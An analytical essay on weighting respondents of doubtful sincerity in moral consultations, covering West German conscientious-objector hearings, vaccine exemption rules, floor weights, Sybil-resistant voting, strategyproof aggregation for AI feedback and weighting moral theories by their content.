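The number of cases has also grown. Appeals courts decided about five a year in the first decade after the 1993 act, about ten a year in the second and almost 16 a year after that. Wang suspects that the easy test encouraged both true believers and "make-believers". But claims also became more likely to succeed, which gives sincere prisoners more reason to sue. An earlier study found that courts upheld government rules under their strictest review in 59 per cent of religious cases between 1990 and 2003. In Wang's smaller sample from 2016 to 2022, they did so in 6 of 19 cases, though the two samples differ in several ways.

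### The examination of conscience in West Germany

West Germany changed its rule about sincerity much more abruptly. Its 1949 constitution says that nobody may be forced into armed military service against their conscience. When it introduced conscription in 1956, parliament required objectors to prove at an oral hearing that they objected on grounds of conscience. The historian Patrick Bernhard describes in *Kriegsdienstverweigerung per Postkarte* how these hearings worked and why the government tried to abolish them.

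A young man applied in writing and then attended a hearing. A lawyer from the defence ministry chaired it without a vote, and three lay assessors voted on his case. He had to make a credible case that his conscience forbade him any use of weapons. If he lost, he could go to a second board and then to an administrative court.

The boards soon developed standard questions, such as the well-known one about whether an objector would shoot down a bomber pilot who was about to kill 5,000 people. The Federal Administrative Court had ruled out such test questions, but the boards kept asking them. Objectors' associations circulated model answers, so candidates could rehearse convincing accounts of their conscience decades before chatbots made this easy.

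About 140,000 cases ended in a final decision between 1957 and 1974, and the applicant won 74.4 per cent of them. One case in ten was settled only in court. By 1974 the president of the administrative court in Düsseldorf was complaining that the average hearing lasted barely an hour, too short to examine the evidence properly. Another senior judge, Gerhard Meyer-Hentschel, said that the result often depended on chance. The defence ministry concluded that the examination had never filtered applicants as it had hoped.

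The errors also favoured some applicants over others. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Wehrpflichtgesetzes und des Zivildienstgesetzes* (1975), a reform bill from the governing Social Democrats and Free Democrats, criticised the procedure for giving an advantage to men who expressed themselves well. The American prisoners without lawyers had a similar problem in their written filings.

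After the army called them up, some of the rejected men still refused to carry weapons. The army arrested them, and some acquired criminal records. This is unusually good evidence of wrongful exclusion, because a man who had invented his objection to get a more comfortable posting would have had little reason to go that far. In 1974 the objectors' associations estimated that several hundred such men were in cells and prisons, but could document only a few dozen cases. Two soldiers killed themselves after the boards rejected them, one in 1972 and one in 1974.

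Even an accurate count of the men who resisted would be a minimum. Others may have been just as sincere and given in.

### Recognition by postcard

The first attempt at reform failed in 1976, when the federal president, Walter Scheel, refused to sign the law. The coalition tried again the next year, and the new law took effect in August 1977. A man whom the army had not yet called up now only had to declare in writing that he objected on grounds of conscience, and the state accepted his claim automatically. A postcard was enough, so people called it the postcard law.

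Men already in the army and reservists would still face an examination, but the coalition proposed a rebuttable presumption of sincerity for them. Under the bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Wehrpflichtgesetzes und des Zivildienstgesetzes* (1977), the applicant was to explain his decision plausibly, as far as his powers of expression allowed. If the committee remained in doubt, it had to recognise him unless his conduct as a whole made the claim unbelievable. It could refuse him only on facts that a court could check.

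This wording puts the burden of persuasion on the doubter, adjusts the explanation required of the applicant to how well he can speak, and keeps a committee from rejecting him on an impression nobody else can examine. It would suit the animal panel well, although "unbelievable" is no more precise than the European court's "solid, cogent evidence".

The conservative opposition preferred the opposite default. A later proposal, the Bundestag's *Änderungsantrag der Fraktion der CDU/CSU* (1980), would have required a committee to refuse an applicant unless it was convinced of his conscience. The two rules differ only in doubtful cases, but those are probably common when a committee has spent an hour talking to a stranger about his conscience.

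Applications rose steeply once a postcard was enough. Bernhard reports that 45,000 men declared themselves objectors between the law's entry into force and mid-December 1977, an increase of 230 per cent on the same period a year earlier, which implies about 13,600 applications in that earlier period. The ministry memo he cites is dated 22 November, so the 45,000 may cover a shorter period. The defence ministry told the Federal Constitutional Court to expect up to 140,000 applications in 1978.

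The court suspended the law on 7 December 1977 and annulled it on 13 April 1978. It held that only men with a genuine objection of conscience could refuse armed service, while the new law let everyone choose. It also found that the state had too few places in civilian service, which objectors had to perform instead. An objector was therefore more likely than an ordinary conscript to avoid service altogether, which gave men with no moral objection a good reason to send a postcard.

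According to Bernhard, the army's needs mattered more to the judges than their published reasons suggest. Shortly before the judgment, one judge told lawyers in confidence that the army's ability to function had to be the starting point.

The coalition's 1977 bill also allowed the government to bring back the examination for everyone if the army ran short of conscripts. The Free Democrats' youth wing had objected when the defence minister first proposed this, arguing that a basic right shouldn't depend on the army's staffing plans.

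A rise in the number of people faking objections can justify a less protective standard, but a shortage of conscripts isn't evidence of faking. A hundred thousand honest objectors could trigger the examination as easily as the same number of dishonest ones. An organiser who announces that they will drop the presumption of sincerity if "too many" people profess some view would make the same mistake.

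### Two explanations for the same surge

Some of the extra postcards may have come from sincere men whom the old examination would have deterred, so the increase doesn't show how many men lied. The examination was unpleasant and might end in rejection, and a shy man with a real objection could well have decided to serve quietly instead.

Suppose there are *S* men with a sincere objection and *P* men without one. Under the old rule, a share *a*₀ of the sincere men and *b*₀ of the others apply, and under the new rule the shares are *a*₁ and *b*₁. The number of applications then rises by

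*S*(*a*₁ − *a*₀) + *P*(*b*₁ − *b*₀).

The first part consists of sincere men whom the old rule deterred, and the second of pretenders whom the new rule attracted. Official statistics report only the sum of the two. The table shows two invented splits of the German totals.

| Period and assumption | Sincere | Pretending | Total | Share pretending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976, oral examination | 12,000 | 1,600 | 13,600 | 12% |
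| 1977, if the examination had mainly deterred sincere men | 40,000 | 5,000 | 45,000 | 11% |
| 1977, if the postcard mainly attracted pretenders | 14,000 | 31,000 | 45,000 | 69% |

In the middle row, the number of pretenders triples, but they make up a slightly smaller share of applicants than before. Someone who saw only the totals couldn't tell this case from the last one.

The number of sincere objectors wasn't fixed either. Applications had already grown from a few thousand a year before 1968 to 41,000 in 1976, while the examination was still in force. Bernhard attributes this mainly to a broad change in values, as people came to value independence more and obedience and duty less. Timing may also have added to the surge, since some men had probably waited for the easier law and others may have hurried to apply before the court could stop it.

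Better evidence would have to come from outside the procedure. An anonymous survey before the change, in which young men had nothing to gain from any answer, could have estimated how many objected to armed service. If 7 per cent had said they objected but only 2 per cent applied, the examination was probably deterring sincere men. The animal panel could ask its question in an ordinary survey that no company will act on, then compare the answers with those of the panel. If the two groups were otherwise alike, a much larger share of zeros on the panel would suggest strategic answers.

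### School vaccine exemptions

American states require children to be vaccinated before they start school, and most let parents refuse for religious or other non-medical reasons. Some of these states ask only for a signature, while others require a notarised statement, a counselling session or a new application every year. Because the procedures differ between states and sometimes change, exemption rates show how strongly the effort of applying affects the number of people who profess an objection.

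Omer, Richards and colleagues (2012), in *Vaccination Policies and Rates of Exemption from Immunization*, found that states with easy exemption procedures had non-medical exemption rates more than twice those of states with difficult ones. The procedures may not have caused the gap. States whose residents distrust vaccines may elect legislators who make refusal easy, and those states would have high rates under any rule.

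Studying a change within one state avoids most of that problem. From 2011, parents in Washington who wanted an exemption had to get a health worker's signature confirming that they had been told about the benefits and risks of vaccination. In a 2018 study, Omer and other colleagues estimated that exemptions fell by about 40 per cent.

Some of the parents who stopped claiming exemptions had probably never objected to vaccines. If a school wants paperwork by Monday and the vaccination record is lost, signing an exemption form is quicker than making an appointment. These parents profess a view they don't hold, but only to save time. Some sincere objectors may also have given up because they had no car or free afternoon, and others may have changed their minds after talking to a doctor. The fall in exemptions combines these effects, and only the first is a drop in insincere claims.

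Stricter rules can also lead people to seek a different kind of exemption. California abolished non-medical vaccine exemptions in 2016, and the share of kindergarten children with medical exemptions roughly tripled within a year, to about 0.5 per cent. Some of those children had presumably qualified all along, but their parents had used the simpler non-medical form. Other parents may have found a cooperative doctor. Total exemptions still fell a great deal.

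Exemptions have since become more common nationally. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that 3.6 per cent of kindergarten children had an exemption from at least one vaccine in the 2024–25 school year, up from 3.3 per cent the year before. In Idaho, where a parent's signed statement is enough, the figure was above 15 per cent. The procedure alone can't explain the national rise, because people can become more sceptical of vaccines without any change in the procedure.

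A state also has a reason to make exemptions difficult that doesn't apply to the animal panel. An unvaccinated child can infect others, so the state may want fewer exemptions even if every parent is sincere. A public consultation has no comparable reason to discourage sincere people from answering.

### Longer service as a sign of sincerity

The Constitutional Court's 1978 judgment allowed the German government to abolish the oral examination if it expanded civilian service, made it as demanding as military service and extended it to at least 24 months. A man's willingness to accept this burden could then replace an examination of his conscience.

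In 1984 a new conservative-led government largely adopted the plan its parties had fought in the 1970s. It replaced the hearing with a written procedure for most applicants, but made civilian service a third longer than military service (20 months versus 15). The court upheld this system in 1985 and treated applicants' willingness to serve longer as important evidence of a genuine decision of conscience.

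Economists call this a costly signal. Suppose recognition as an objector is worth *v* to a sincere man and *u* to a pretender, and the extra service is a burden of *c* to each. If *u* < *c* < *v*, the sincere man applies and the pretender doesn't, so nobody needs to question either. The method doesn't require a theory of how liars behave, and nobody is judged insincere for speaking hesitantly.

It works only if the burden falls between the two values for nearly everyone, which is unlikely because the same five months are much harder on some men than on others. A student whose parents support him might lose little more than time. A man whose wages feed a child could lose his savings, and might join the army despite a strong objection.

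Suppose that the longer service deters 70 of 100 pretenders but only 20 of 100 sincere men. The share of pretenders among applicants falls from 50 per cent to 27 per cent, a better result than most interviews could achieve. But if 40 of the sincere men have families to support, and all 20 who are deterred come from that group, half of the sincere men with families have lost their right in practice.

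Some men also objected to civilian service, because they saw it as part of the same military system. The 1977 bill had offered them at least two and a half years of ordinary employment in a recognised workplace or social institution, so those who objected to the most would have had the longest commitment.

The sign can also mislead in the other direction, because a man who would rather sleep at home than in barracks may prefer 20 months in a hospital to 15 in the army without any moral objection to weapons. His choice shows how much he wants to avoid the army but reveals little about why. To filter out such men, the state would have to make civilian service even longer or less pleasant, which would also deter more of the sincere men.

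Even before the system existed, Bernhard recounts, German critics argued that the constitution forbids the state to interfere with decisions of conscience by deliberately making the alternative burdensome. On their view, a penalty for using a right is wrong even if it accurately identifies sincere people. A defender could answer that longer civilian service partly offset burdens that only soldiers faced, such as living under military discipline. That reply supports only enough extra months to make the two services equally hard, so it can't justify adding more to deter pretenders.

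The longer service reduced applications at first. Bernhard reports a sudden drop soon after the 1984 reform, but numbers were rising steeply again by the end of the decade and passed 100,000 a year in the 1990s. As with the surge of 1977, we can't tell from the totals how many of the men who stayed away in the mid-1980s would have been pretending.

Germany suspended conscription in 2011, and compulsory civilian service ended with it, but the right to object remains. Applicants now submit a CV and a detailed personal statement. A civilian federal agency recognises them if their reasons could justify an objection and it knows of no grounds to doubt that those reasons are true. A law that took effect in January 2026 requires young men to fill in a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve in the military, but service stays voluntary unless parliament decides otherwise. Without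 compulsory civilian service as a test, the decision depends mainly on the personal statement, which again favours people who write well and which a chatbot can now write.

An organiser of a moral survey might still test sincerity by asking for a sacrifice, for instance by counting only those who give up a Saturday to discuss their answers. Suppose the animal panel does this, and the poultry company gives its ten employees paid leave to attend. All ten come. Of the 90 honest members, 20 stay at home because they have children to look after or shifts they can't swap. If their views are typical of the honest members, the panel's average falls from 0.36 with no test to 0.35, further from the honest result of 0.40. The company could pay everyone's wages and childcare to bring the 20 back, but attendance would then be a much smaller sacrifice and correspondingly weaker evidence of sincerity.

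## Floor weights and how they can be gamed

A presumption of sincerity reduces the number of people a test rejects, while a floor weight limits how much weight each rejected person loses. The organiser chooses a fraction *f* between 0 and 1, and any respondent the test flags as suspect keeps at least that fraction of a full weight. With a floor of 0.5, a flagged member of the animal panel counts as at least half a person, however strong the suspicion.

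If the test flags a share *r* of some group, and the organiser cuts every flagged member to the floor, the group's average weight is

(1 − *r*) × 1 + *r* × *f* = 1 − *r*(1 − *f*).

Setting *f* = 0 amounts to exclusion, while *f* = 1 gives one person, one vote, and the test has no effect. The table uses Bond and DePaulo's finding that people judging by manner flagged 39 per cent of honest speakers and 47 per cent of liars.

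| Floor | Average weight of honest respondents | Average weight of pretenders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exclusion) | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 1 (one person, one vote) | 1 | 1 |

The floor shrinks both penalties by the same factor, so the test does less harm but is no better at telling the two groups apart. The floor also shrinks losses by the same factor when both groups are honest. In the earlier bell-curve example, the test wrongly flagged 16 per cent of one group and 31 per cent of the other. A floor of 0.5 halves the loss in each, so the second group still loses about twice as much as the first. Raising the cut-off also reduced both losses, but the second group then lost three times as much as the first. An organiser can use both safeguards, and their effects multiply, so a standard of proof that halves *r*, combined with a floor of 0.5, cuts a group's loss to a quarter.

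A floor also pulls the joint result towards the result with no test. Giving flagged people a weight of *f* blends two versions of the panel, one that counts everybody and one that counts only the people the test cleared, so the average always lies between those two results. When the strict test's errors fell on the members with unusual views, exclusion gave 0.29 and no test gave 0.36, so a floor of 0.5 gives 0.33. That is further from the honest result of 0.40 than having no test. An intermediate floor can be the most accurate option only if the honest result lies between the other two, but it limits the possible error when an organiser doesn't know whether the test's errors are biased.

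### Half a vote

An organiser who cared only about expected loss would have no reason to set a floor weight strictly between 0 and 1. If losses change linearly with the weight, giving a respondent a weight of *w* produces an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*E*(1 − *w*) + *pIw*, where *p* is again the probability of insincerity and *E* and *I* are the losses from wrongful exclusion and inclusion. This is linear in *w*, so a weight of 0 or 1 always minimises it.

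An intermediate floor needs a reason why the harm of losing weight is not proportional to the amount lost, and the best candidate is equal standing. Dropping from half a vote to none is arguably worse than dropping from a full vote to half, because the person no longer takes part in the decision. John Stuart Mill made a similar distinction in 1861, when he proposed extra votes for educated people. He thought anyone could rightly feel insulted at having no say, but only a fool would be offended that better judges had a larger say.

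In Mill's scheme, a smaller vote implied that its holder knew less about politics. On the animal panel, it implies that its holder is probably lying, which many people would find harder to accept. A member with half a vote also has to keep attending meetings under suspicion. And a weight of 0.5 is wrong in every individual case, because a sincere member deserves full weight and an insincere one deserves none.

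This objection is strongest when people have a say because the decision affects them. It is weaker when their answers serve as evidence about what hens are owed, since discounting doubtful evidence is ordinary practice. The company could avoid open insult by keeping the weights secret, but then a wrongly suspected member couldn't contest the suspicion. It would do better to reduce weights for reasons other than suspicion, such as missing proof of identity.

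### Floors for people and floors for theories

An organiser who combines moral theories can also guarantee each theory a minimum weight, but that minimum is a share of a fixed total, whereas a floor for people is a fraction of one person's weight and always leaves room for another respondent. If the organiser guarantees each of *m* theories a share *g*, only 1 − *mg* remains to distribute according to the arguments or the number of supporters. At 5 per cent each, ten theories use up half the weight. Twenty use up all of it, and every theory then counts equally, however good the reasons for it. The organiser could not give twenty-one theories 5 per cent each, so someone has to decide which theories to include.

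A floor for theories can also make one believer very powerful. If a single member of the 100-person panel thinks insects matter as much as mammals, a 5 per cent guarantee gives that view the weight of five people. The organiser may want this, since rare views would otherwise have little influence. But the guarantee would give the same weight to "reciprocal husbandry", the invented doctrine that hens consent to the cage, if one poultry employee professed it. Splitting an existing theory into variants has a similar effect. The organiser could instead reserve a fixed 20 per cent for guarantees and divide it among all the theories. Each new theory would then reduce the others' guarantees without changing the remaining 80 per cent.

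### Lying when the penalty has a limit

A floor makes lying less risky, because a pretender on the animal panel keeps a weight of at least *f*. Suppose a campaigner thinks the right answer is 0.6 and the other members average 0.4. If she answers honestly, she pulls the average up in proportion to the difference, 0.2. If she answers 1, the difference is 0.6, and her pull is still proportional to 0.6*f* if the test flags her. Once *f* exceeds about a third, she gains by lying even if she is certain the test will flag her.

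The poultry employees have even less to lose by answering falsely, because their honest answers match the average of the other members and so don't shift the result. Any floor above 0 therefore makes a false answer worthwhile for them.

How much this matters depends on how good the test is. A test that flags 47 per cent of liars wouldn't deter the campaigner even with no floor, because her expected pull would be 0.53 × 0.6, or about 0.32, which is more than she would get by being honest. So a floor reduces deterrence only a little when the test is poor, which is also when honest people most need protection. With a very accurate test, a high floor would lose most of the test's value.

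### One person with many accounts

A floor is much easier to exploit when one person can take part under several identities. Someone with *k* identities keeps a total weight of at least *kf*, even if the organiser suspects all of them. On an open web form with a floor of 0.1, a person who submits 1,000 forms keeps the weight of 100 full respondents, which is more than the combined weight of the animal panel's honest members.

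A way of counting that ignored duplicate votes would solve the problem without identity checks. In *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) investigate which voting rules could do this. They require that nobody gains by casting the same vote again under another name, and that nobody does better by abstaining. If a rule meets both conditions, adding an exact copy of an existing vote can't improve the result for people with that preference, because then one of them would gain by voting twice. It can't worsen the result for them either, because then a real voter casting that vote would do better by abstaining. So if voters are never indifferent between two results, the copy can't change the result.

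Such a rule can therefore depend on which opinions are present, but not on how many people hold them. A 99-to-1 split counts the same as a 1-to-1 split. If two options have one voter each, nothing distinguishes them, so the rule has to favour one in advance. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove more generally that no such rule treats all options alike if voters may rank them in any order.

Using a lottery helps very little. A 2008 result by Vincent Conitzer covers rules that use a lottery, treat all voters alike and all options alike, and stop people from gaining by casting different votes under different names. Every such rule either picks an option at random or picks a random pair and chooses between them by coin toss unless all voters prefer the same one, in which case that option wins.

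A numerical scale allows more options, because people usually prefer results closer to their own answer. The company could announce 0.4 in advance and keep it unless every answer was higher or every answer was lower, in which case it would use the answer closest to 0.4. Duplicate answers would never change the result under this rule. But one person who answered 0.4 could keep the result there even if 99 others sincerely answered 0.8.

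Another approach is to count the fake votes but offset them. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) adds imaginary votes for the status quo. Suppose 20 of 100 accounts are fake and the organiser adds 20 such votes. The fake accounts can no longer force through a change that most of the 80 honest voters oppose. But if the fake accounts vote against a change, it needs the support of 61 of the 80 honest voters to pass.

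When fakes make up more than a third of the accounts, adding enough votes for the status quo to offset them means that even a unanimous honest electorate can't change anything. Abstention by honest voters makes this worse, since whoever controls the fakes can make all of them vote. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule gives a better trade-off if any honest voter may abstain. On a moral question, giving the extra weight to the status quo is also contestable. For the animal panel, the status quo would be whatever number the menu system already used, which might be 0.

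### A floor in use

Tournesol is a platform whose users compare YouTube videos and jointly score how widely each should be recommended. Since 2023, it has given untrusted accounts a minimum vote. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) explains how it works. By the paper's September 2024 version, the platform had over 10,000 active users.

An account starts with full trust if its email address comes from an organisation where one person can't easily obtain many addresses, such as the World Health Organization. An address from a free provider earns no trust by itself, but trusted users can vouch for other people. The platform caps the total trust that one user's vouches can add at four times the trust that the user would have without them, even if the user vouches for thousands of invented accounts.

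Users asked the platform to value untrusted accounts as well, so it gives them a minimum voting right, which it calculates for each video. It sets the minimum so that the extra weight this creates is at most 2 plus a tenth of the trusted users' combined weight. If that combined weight is 50, the limit is 7. Seventy accounts with no trust would then count for 0.1 each, and 7,000 for 0.001 each. However many fake accounts there were, they could not hold more than 7 of the 57 units of weight, or about 12 per cent.

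This security can leave honest users without a suitable address with almost no weight. If 70 of them have rated the video and an attacker adds 6,930 fake accounts, the honest users' combined weight falls from 7 to 0.07. Because an attacker can shrink the minimum this far, it is not a floor in the full sense. Without proof of identity, an organiser can promise every account a fixed minimum or limit the total weight of the fakes, but not both.

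The Tournesol rule largely avoids casting suspicion on people's honesty, because a reduced weight under that rule means only that a proof is missing.

### What proof of identity costs

The company can easily check that each member of the animal panel is a different person, because it can invite 100 people by post and check their names at the door. An open online consultation needs another way to stop one participant from running several accounts. *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes schemes that blockchain networks use for this. Idena sets participants a test meant to show that they are human and unique, and Humanode scans their faces in three dimensions. Tests like Idena's become less reliable as programs get better at passing for people. Face scans require people to hand over data about a face they can't change if the data leak.

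A personhood credential is meant to let people reveal less about themselves. An issuer checks someone's evidence once, and the person can then use the credential with many services without showing the evidence again. *Personhood credentials* (2024) warns that frequent checks could frustrate people who are less comfortable with technology, such as many older adults, and that services could systematically exclude anyone without a credential. Some groups may get access later than others, and people whose circumstances change need a way to regain it. The paper also suggests that credentials might give people who currently lack digital identification access to services.

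Requiring official documents would also exclude people. The World Bank estimates that more than 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Many of them are children whose births were never registered (Biometric Update, *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*), so a consultation would turn away fewer adults than that. Online-only checks would affect many more people. According to UNESCAP's *Global Progress in Identification* (2025), 2.9 billion people lack a digital identity they can use for remote transactions, and exclusion disproportionately affects women, rural communities and less educated people. On a question about farm animals, losing rural respondents could also bias the answer.

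Vouching needs no documents. *Tournesol* (2021) describes asking existing users to confirm that an account belongs to a human who uses no other account on the platform. This favours people who already know a user, and friends could vouch for one another's spare accounts.

None of these checks would stop the ten poultry employees, because they are ten real people. Proof of identity only ensures that a floor of *f* gives each pretender *f* and no more.

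### Exaggeration and the median

People who hold a strong view and overstate it are harder to catch than outright pretenders. Suppose five people answer 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9 to a question with no upper limit. Their mean is 4.6. If the last person changes 9 to 20, the mean rises to 6.8, while the median (the middle answer) stays at 4. An investigator would find that this person really does want a high number, has argued for one for years and has never said otherwise. Sincerity tests can miss this kind of exaggeration because they check whether the conviction is real, not whether the number is accurate.

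Capping the scale at 10 reduces the damage, because this person can then raise the mean only to 4.8. But the others can exaggerate too. If all five know what the rest want, and each tries to bring the mean as close as possible to their own number, the three who want 2, 3 and 4 write 0, the two who want 5 and 9 write 10, and the mean settles at 4. It is then very hard to tell from the answers what anyone thinks, and a person who answered honestly while the others exaggerated would lose influence.

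Exaggerating gains nobody anything under a median. The person who wants 9 can change the middle answer only by writing something below 4, which lowers it. A median is therefore strategyproof on a single scale, provided people always prefer a result nearer to their own number. But it doesn't resist duplicates. If the same person adds four accounts that also answer 9, the median becomes 9.

Strategyproofness only partly solves the sincerity problem. Under a strategyproof rule, people do best by reporting the result they want, which may differ from the result they think is right. A campaigner who thinks 0.6 is right and wants the system to use 0.6 has no reason to write 1. But a poultry employee who thinks 0.4 is right and wants the system to use 0 because of his job still does best by writing 0. No way of counting the answers can give him a reason to report his moral view, because his pay depends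 on the result.

A median also gives small minorities little influence. Suppose 72 honest people answer 0.3 and 18 answer 0.8. The mean is 0.4, but the median is 0.3, and it would still be 0.3 if the 18 had answered 0.31. In such a case a floor does nothing for them, because the median is the same whether each of them has a full vote, half a vote or none.

If the majority's answers are spread out, the 18 move the median from the middle of those answers to a point about 63 per cent of the way up. The median still lies among the majority's answers, and its position doesn't depend on how far above them the minority's answers are.

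Tournesol uses a variant that favours objectors. It scores a video near the weighted 20th percentile of its ratings, so a video that half the users love and half detest scores low. Such a rule protects only minorities on one side of the scale. On the animal panel, it would shift influence from people who write high numbers to people who write low ones.

### How a minority can have full weight and lose every dispute

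Whether averaging treats minorities better depends on what the organiser averages. In the Moral Machine project, millions of people said whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Other researchers then proposed recording how much each feature of the situation matters to each respondent as a list of numbers, and averaging the lists. The car would choose whichever option scored higher on the average list.

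In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analyse this proposal for a population with one majority and one minority. They assume that everyone in a group wants the same thing, that people report their lists directly, and that the options vary evenly in every direction. They count how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree.

Even when everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its share of disputes, and it wins a smaller share when the two groups disagree more often. For a minority of 25 per cent, the model implies that it wins about 20 per cent of disputes if the groups agree on half of all choices, but only about 9 per cent if they agree on a sixth.

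Strategic answers make this much worse. Whatever list the minority reports, the majority can report one that makes the average exactly match its real preferences. In any equilibrium where each group settles on a single report and neither could gain by changing it, the majority wins every dispute. For a minority of 25 per cent, such an equilibrium exists as long as the groups disagree on less than about 89 per cent of choices. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members don't need to coordinate if they know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average.

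Everyone in this model has full weight, so a floor of 1 can guarantee that the organiser counts a minority's answers, but not that those answers ever change a decision.

Taking the median of each number in the lists would remove the incentive to misreport in this model, but the majority would win every dispute even if everyone were honest. Random dictatorship, in which the organiser draws one person at random and follows that person's answers, also gives nobody a reason to misreport. It does better for the minority, which decides in 25 per cent of draws.

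A floor also has a clear meaning under random dictatorship, because a flagged respondent with a floor of 0.5 has half the usual chance of selection. Duplicate identities would still increase their owner's chances. The economists and political theorists whom Feffer and colleagues cite find the method unattractive for other reasons: it leaves a great deal to chance, uses only the selected person's views, and seems a poor way to make a momentous decision.

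### Strategic feedback in AI training

Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example with two labellers to illustrate how exaggeration distorts AI training. One labeller values only the first of two features of the system's responses, and the other only the second. Response A offers half a unit of each feature, while response B offers three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. If both labellers are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first labeller's real benefit then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

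Kleine Buening and colleagues' median-based compromise first estimates how much each labeller values each feature, with a margin of error, and takes the median across labellers for each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic medians within those margins. Under their guarantee, the most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons each labeller makes. The guarantee assumes that those comparisons cover the possible policies well, that a response's value to a labeller is a weighted sum of known features, and that the system can adjust the average level of each feature independently of the others.

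Using the median loses some accuracy. With *d* features, *k* labellers and *n* comparisons from each labeller, the upper bound on the shortfall from the best policy grows with √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*). Adding labellers shrinks the first term, which arises because a median differs from an average, but increases the second, which comes from errors in estimating what people value. Doubling the number of labellers without increasing the second term would require four times as many comparisons from each. The factor *k* remains in the bound even if all the labellers want the same thing. The actual loss may be smaller, since this is a worst-case bound.

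The √(*d*/*k*) part may not hold where a minority has distinctive views, because it depends on the median approaching the average as more labellers join. With the 72 and the 18 on the animal panel, the median and the average would stay 0.1 apart however many more people answered in the same proportions.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) removes the incentive to exaggerate by ignoring how strongly people feel. For each query, the developer records only which of two responses each participant prefers. The paper proves that combining these votes is strategyproof if more support for a response never makes it less likely, and if each participant's benefit is a weighted sum of fixed features. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite result does not apply to choices between two options, and this method divides the system's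 behaviour into many such choices.

Random dictatorship belongs to this family of rules. The developer doesn't need a lottery among separate models, because a single model that sometimes gives one answer and sometimes the other can match the lottery's average effect on every participant, or come as close as the developer likes.

Ignoring strength of feeling can greatly reduce welfare when a few people care intensely and most care slightly. If nine participants mildly prefer a response that seriously harms the tenth, random dictatorship chooses it nine times out of ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in the worst case the method loses almost all the welfare the best policy would bring.

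They also tested it on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. It lost only a limited fraction of the possible welfare, because the worst-case pattern did not occur in these data. But some of the 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

For such cases the paper offers a floor on each person's welfare instead of their weight. The developer looks for the policy with the highest total welfare among those that leave nobody below a set level. Raising that level lowers average welfare. This method effectively gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. The proofs of strategyproofness don't cover it, and a participant could presumably gain weight by overstating a harm.

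Random dictatorship is strategyproof only if the developer fixes people's weights before seeing their answers. A sincerity test that flags unusual answers violates this condition and can make honest people misreport. A panellist who thinks 0.8 is right, but expects that answer to attract suspicion, might write 0.6 to keep her full weight. With a floor of *f*, she risks losing only 1 − *f* of her vote by being honest, instead of all of it. If her weight depended only on proof that she is one person, she would have no reason to write anything but 0.8.

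## Weighting theories by their content instead of their believers

Even with a floor weight, a moral theory's influence depends on how many people profess it and how much the organiser trusts them. Content weighting removes that dependence by basing the theory's weight only on the reasons for and against it.

Two other methods weight a theory by who believes it. A headcount gives a theory the share of respondents who profess it. Credential weighting counts some believers for more than others because of their education, standing, consistency or reputation. Suppose 70 of the animal panel's 100 members profess that only human welfare matters, while most of the moral philosophers the company consults reject that view. A headcount gives the theory 70 per cent of the weight, and credential weighting gives it less. Under content weighting, the company disregards who holds the view and judges how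 good the case for it is. The ten poultry employees then gain nothing by professing the theory. They can affect the result only by supplying a new argument, which the company would have reason to welcome whatever their motives.

### From arguments to a decision

The company would first collect theories and arguments from anyone who wanted to send them, and delete names, employers and any mention of how many people agree. An editor would state each theory precisely enough to rank the system's options, together with the best arguments for and against it. Several assessors would then read this material separately, and each would divide 100 per cent of their belief among the theories. The company would use the average of their answers as the weights. (In Baum and Slavkovik's terms, averaging the assessors is still social aggregation, on a much smaller scale.)

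*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends a standard way of combining the weighted theories. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of that theory's reasons for choosing it. The best option has the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the weighted average across theories used in the earlier calculation about caged and barn eggs.

The book's main argument is that people should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. In its example, someone is sure that it is wrong to eat a person, in the moral sense of "person", but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt concerns what chickens experience or what makes something a person. It would be odd if she had to settle that before deciding what to have for dinner, so the same method should cover both kinds of doubt. But the book deliberately leaves open how much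 belief each moral theory deserves, so it explains how to use the assessors' weights but gives very little help in setting them.

An example from *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) shows how the weights work. A diner is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry, and divides her belief among four theories. The percentages below come from the paper, but the scores are invented.

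| Theory | Weight | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The welfare of vertebrates counts too | 30% | −10 | 2 | 1 |
| The welfare of all animals counts | 10% | −10 | −15 | 1 |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20% | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −6.8 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The curry wins, although it ranks last under the theory with the most weight. If the company had weighted the theories by headcount instead, and the four theories had 70, 15, 5 and 10 per cent of the believers, the linguine would have won narrowly, with 0.95 to the curry's 0.90.

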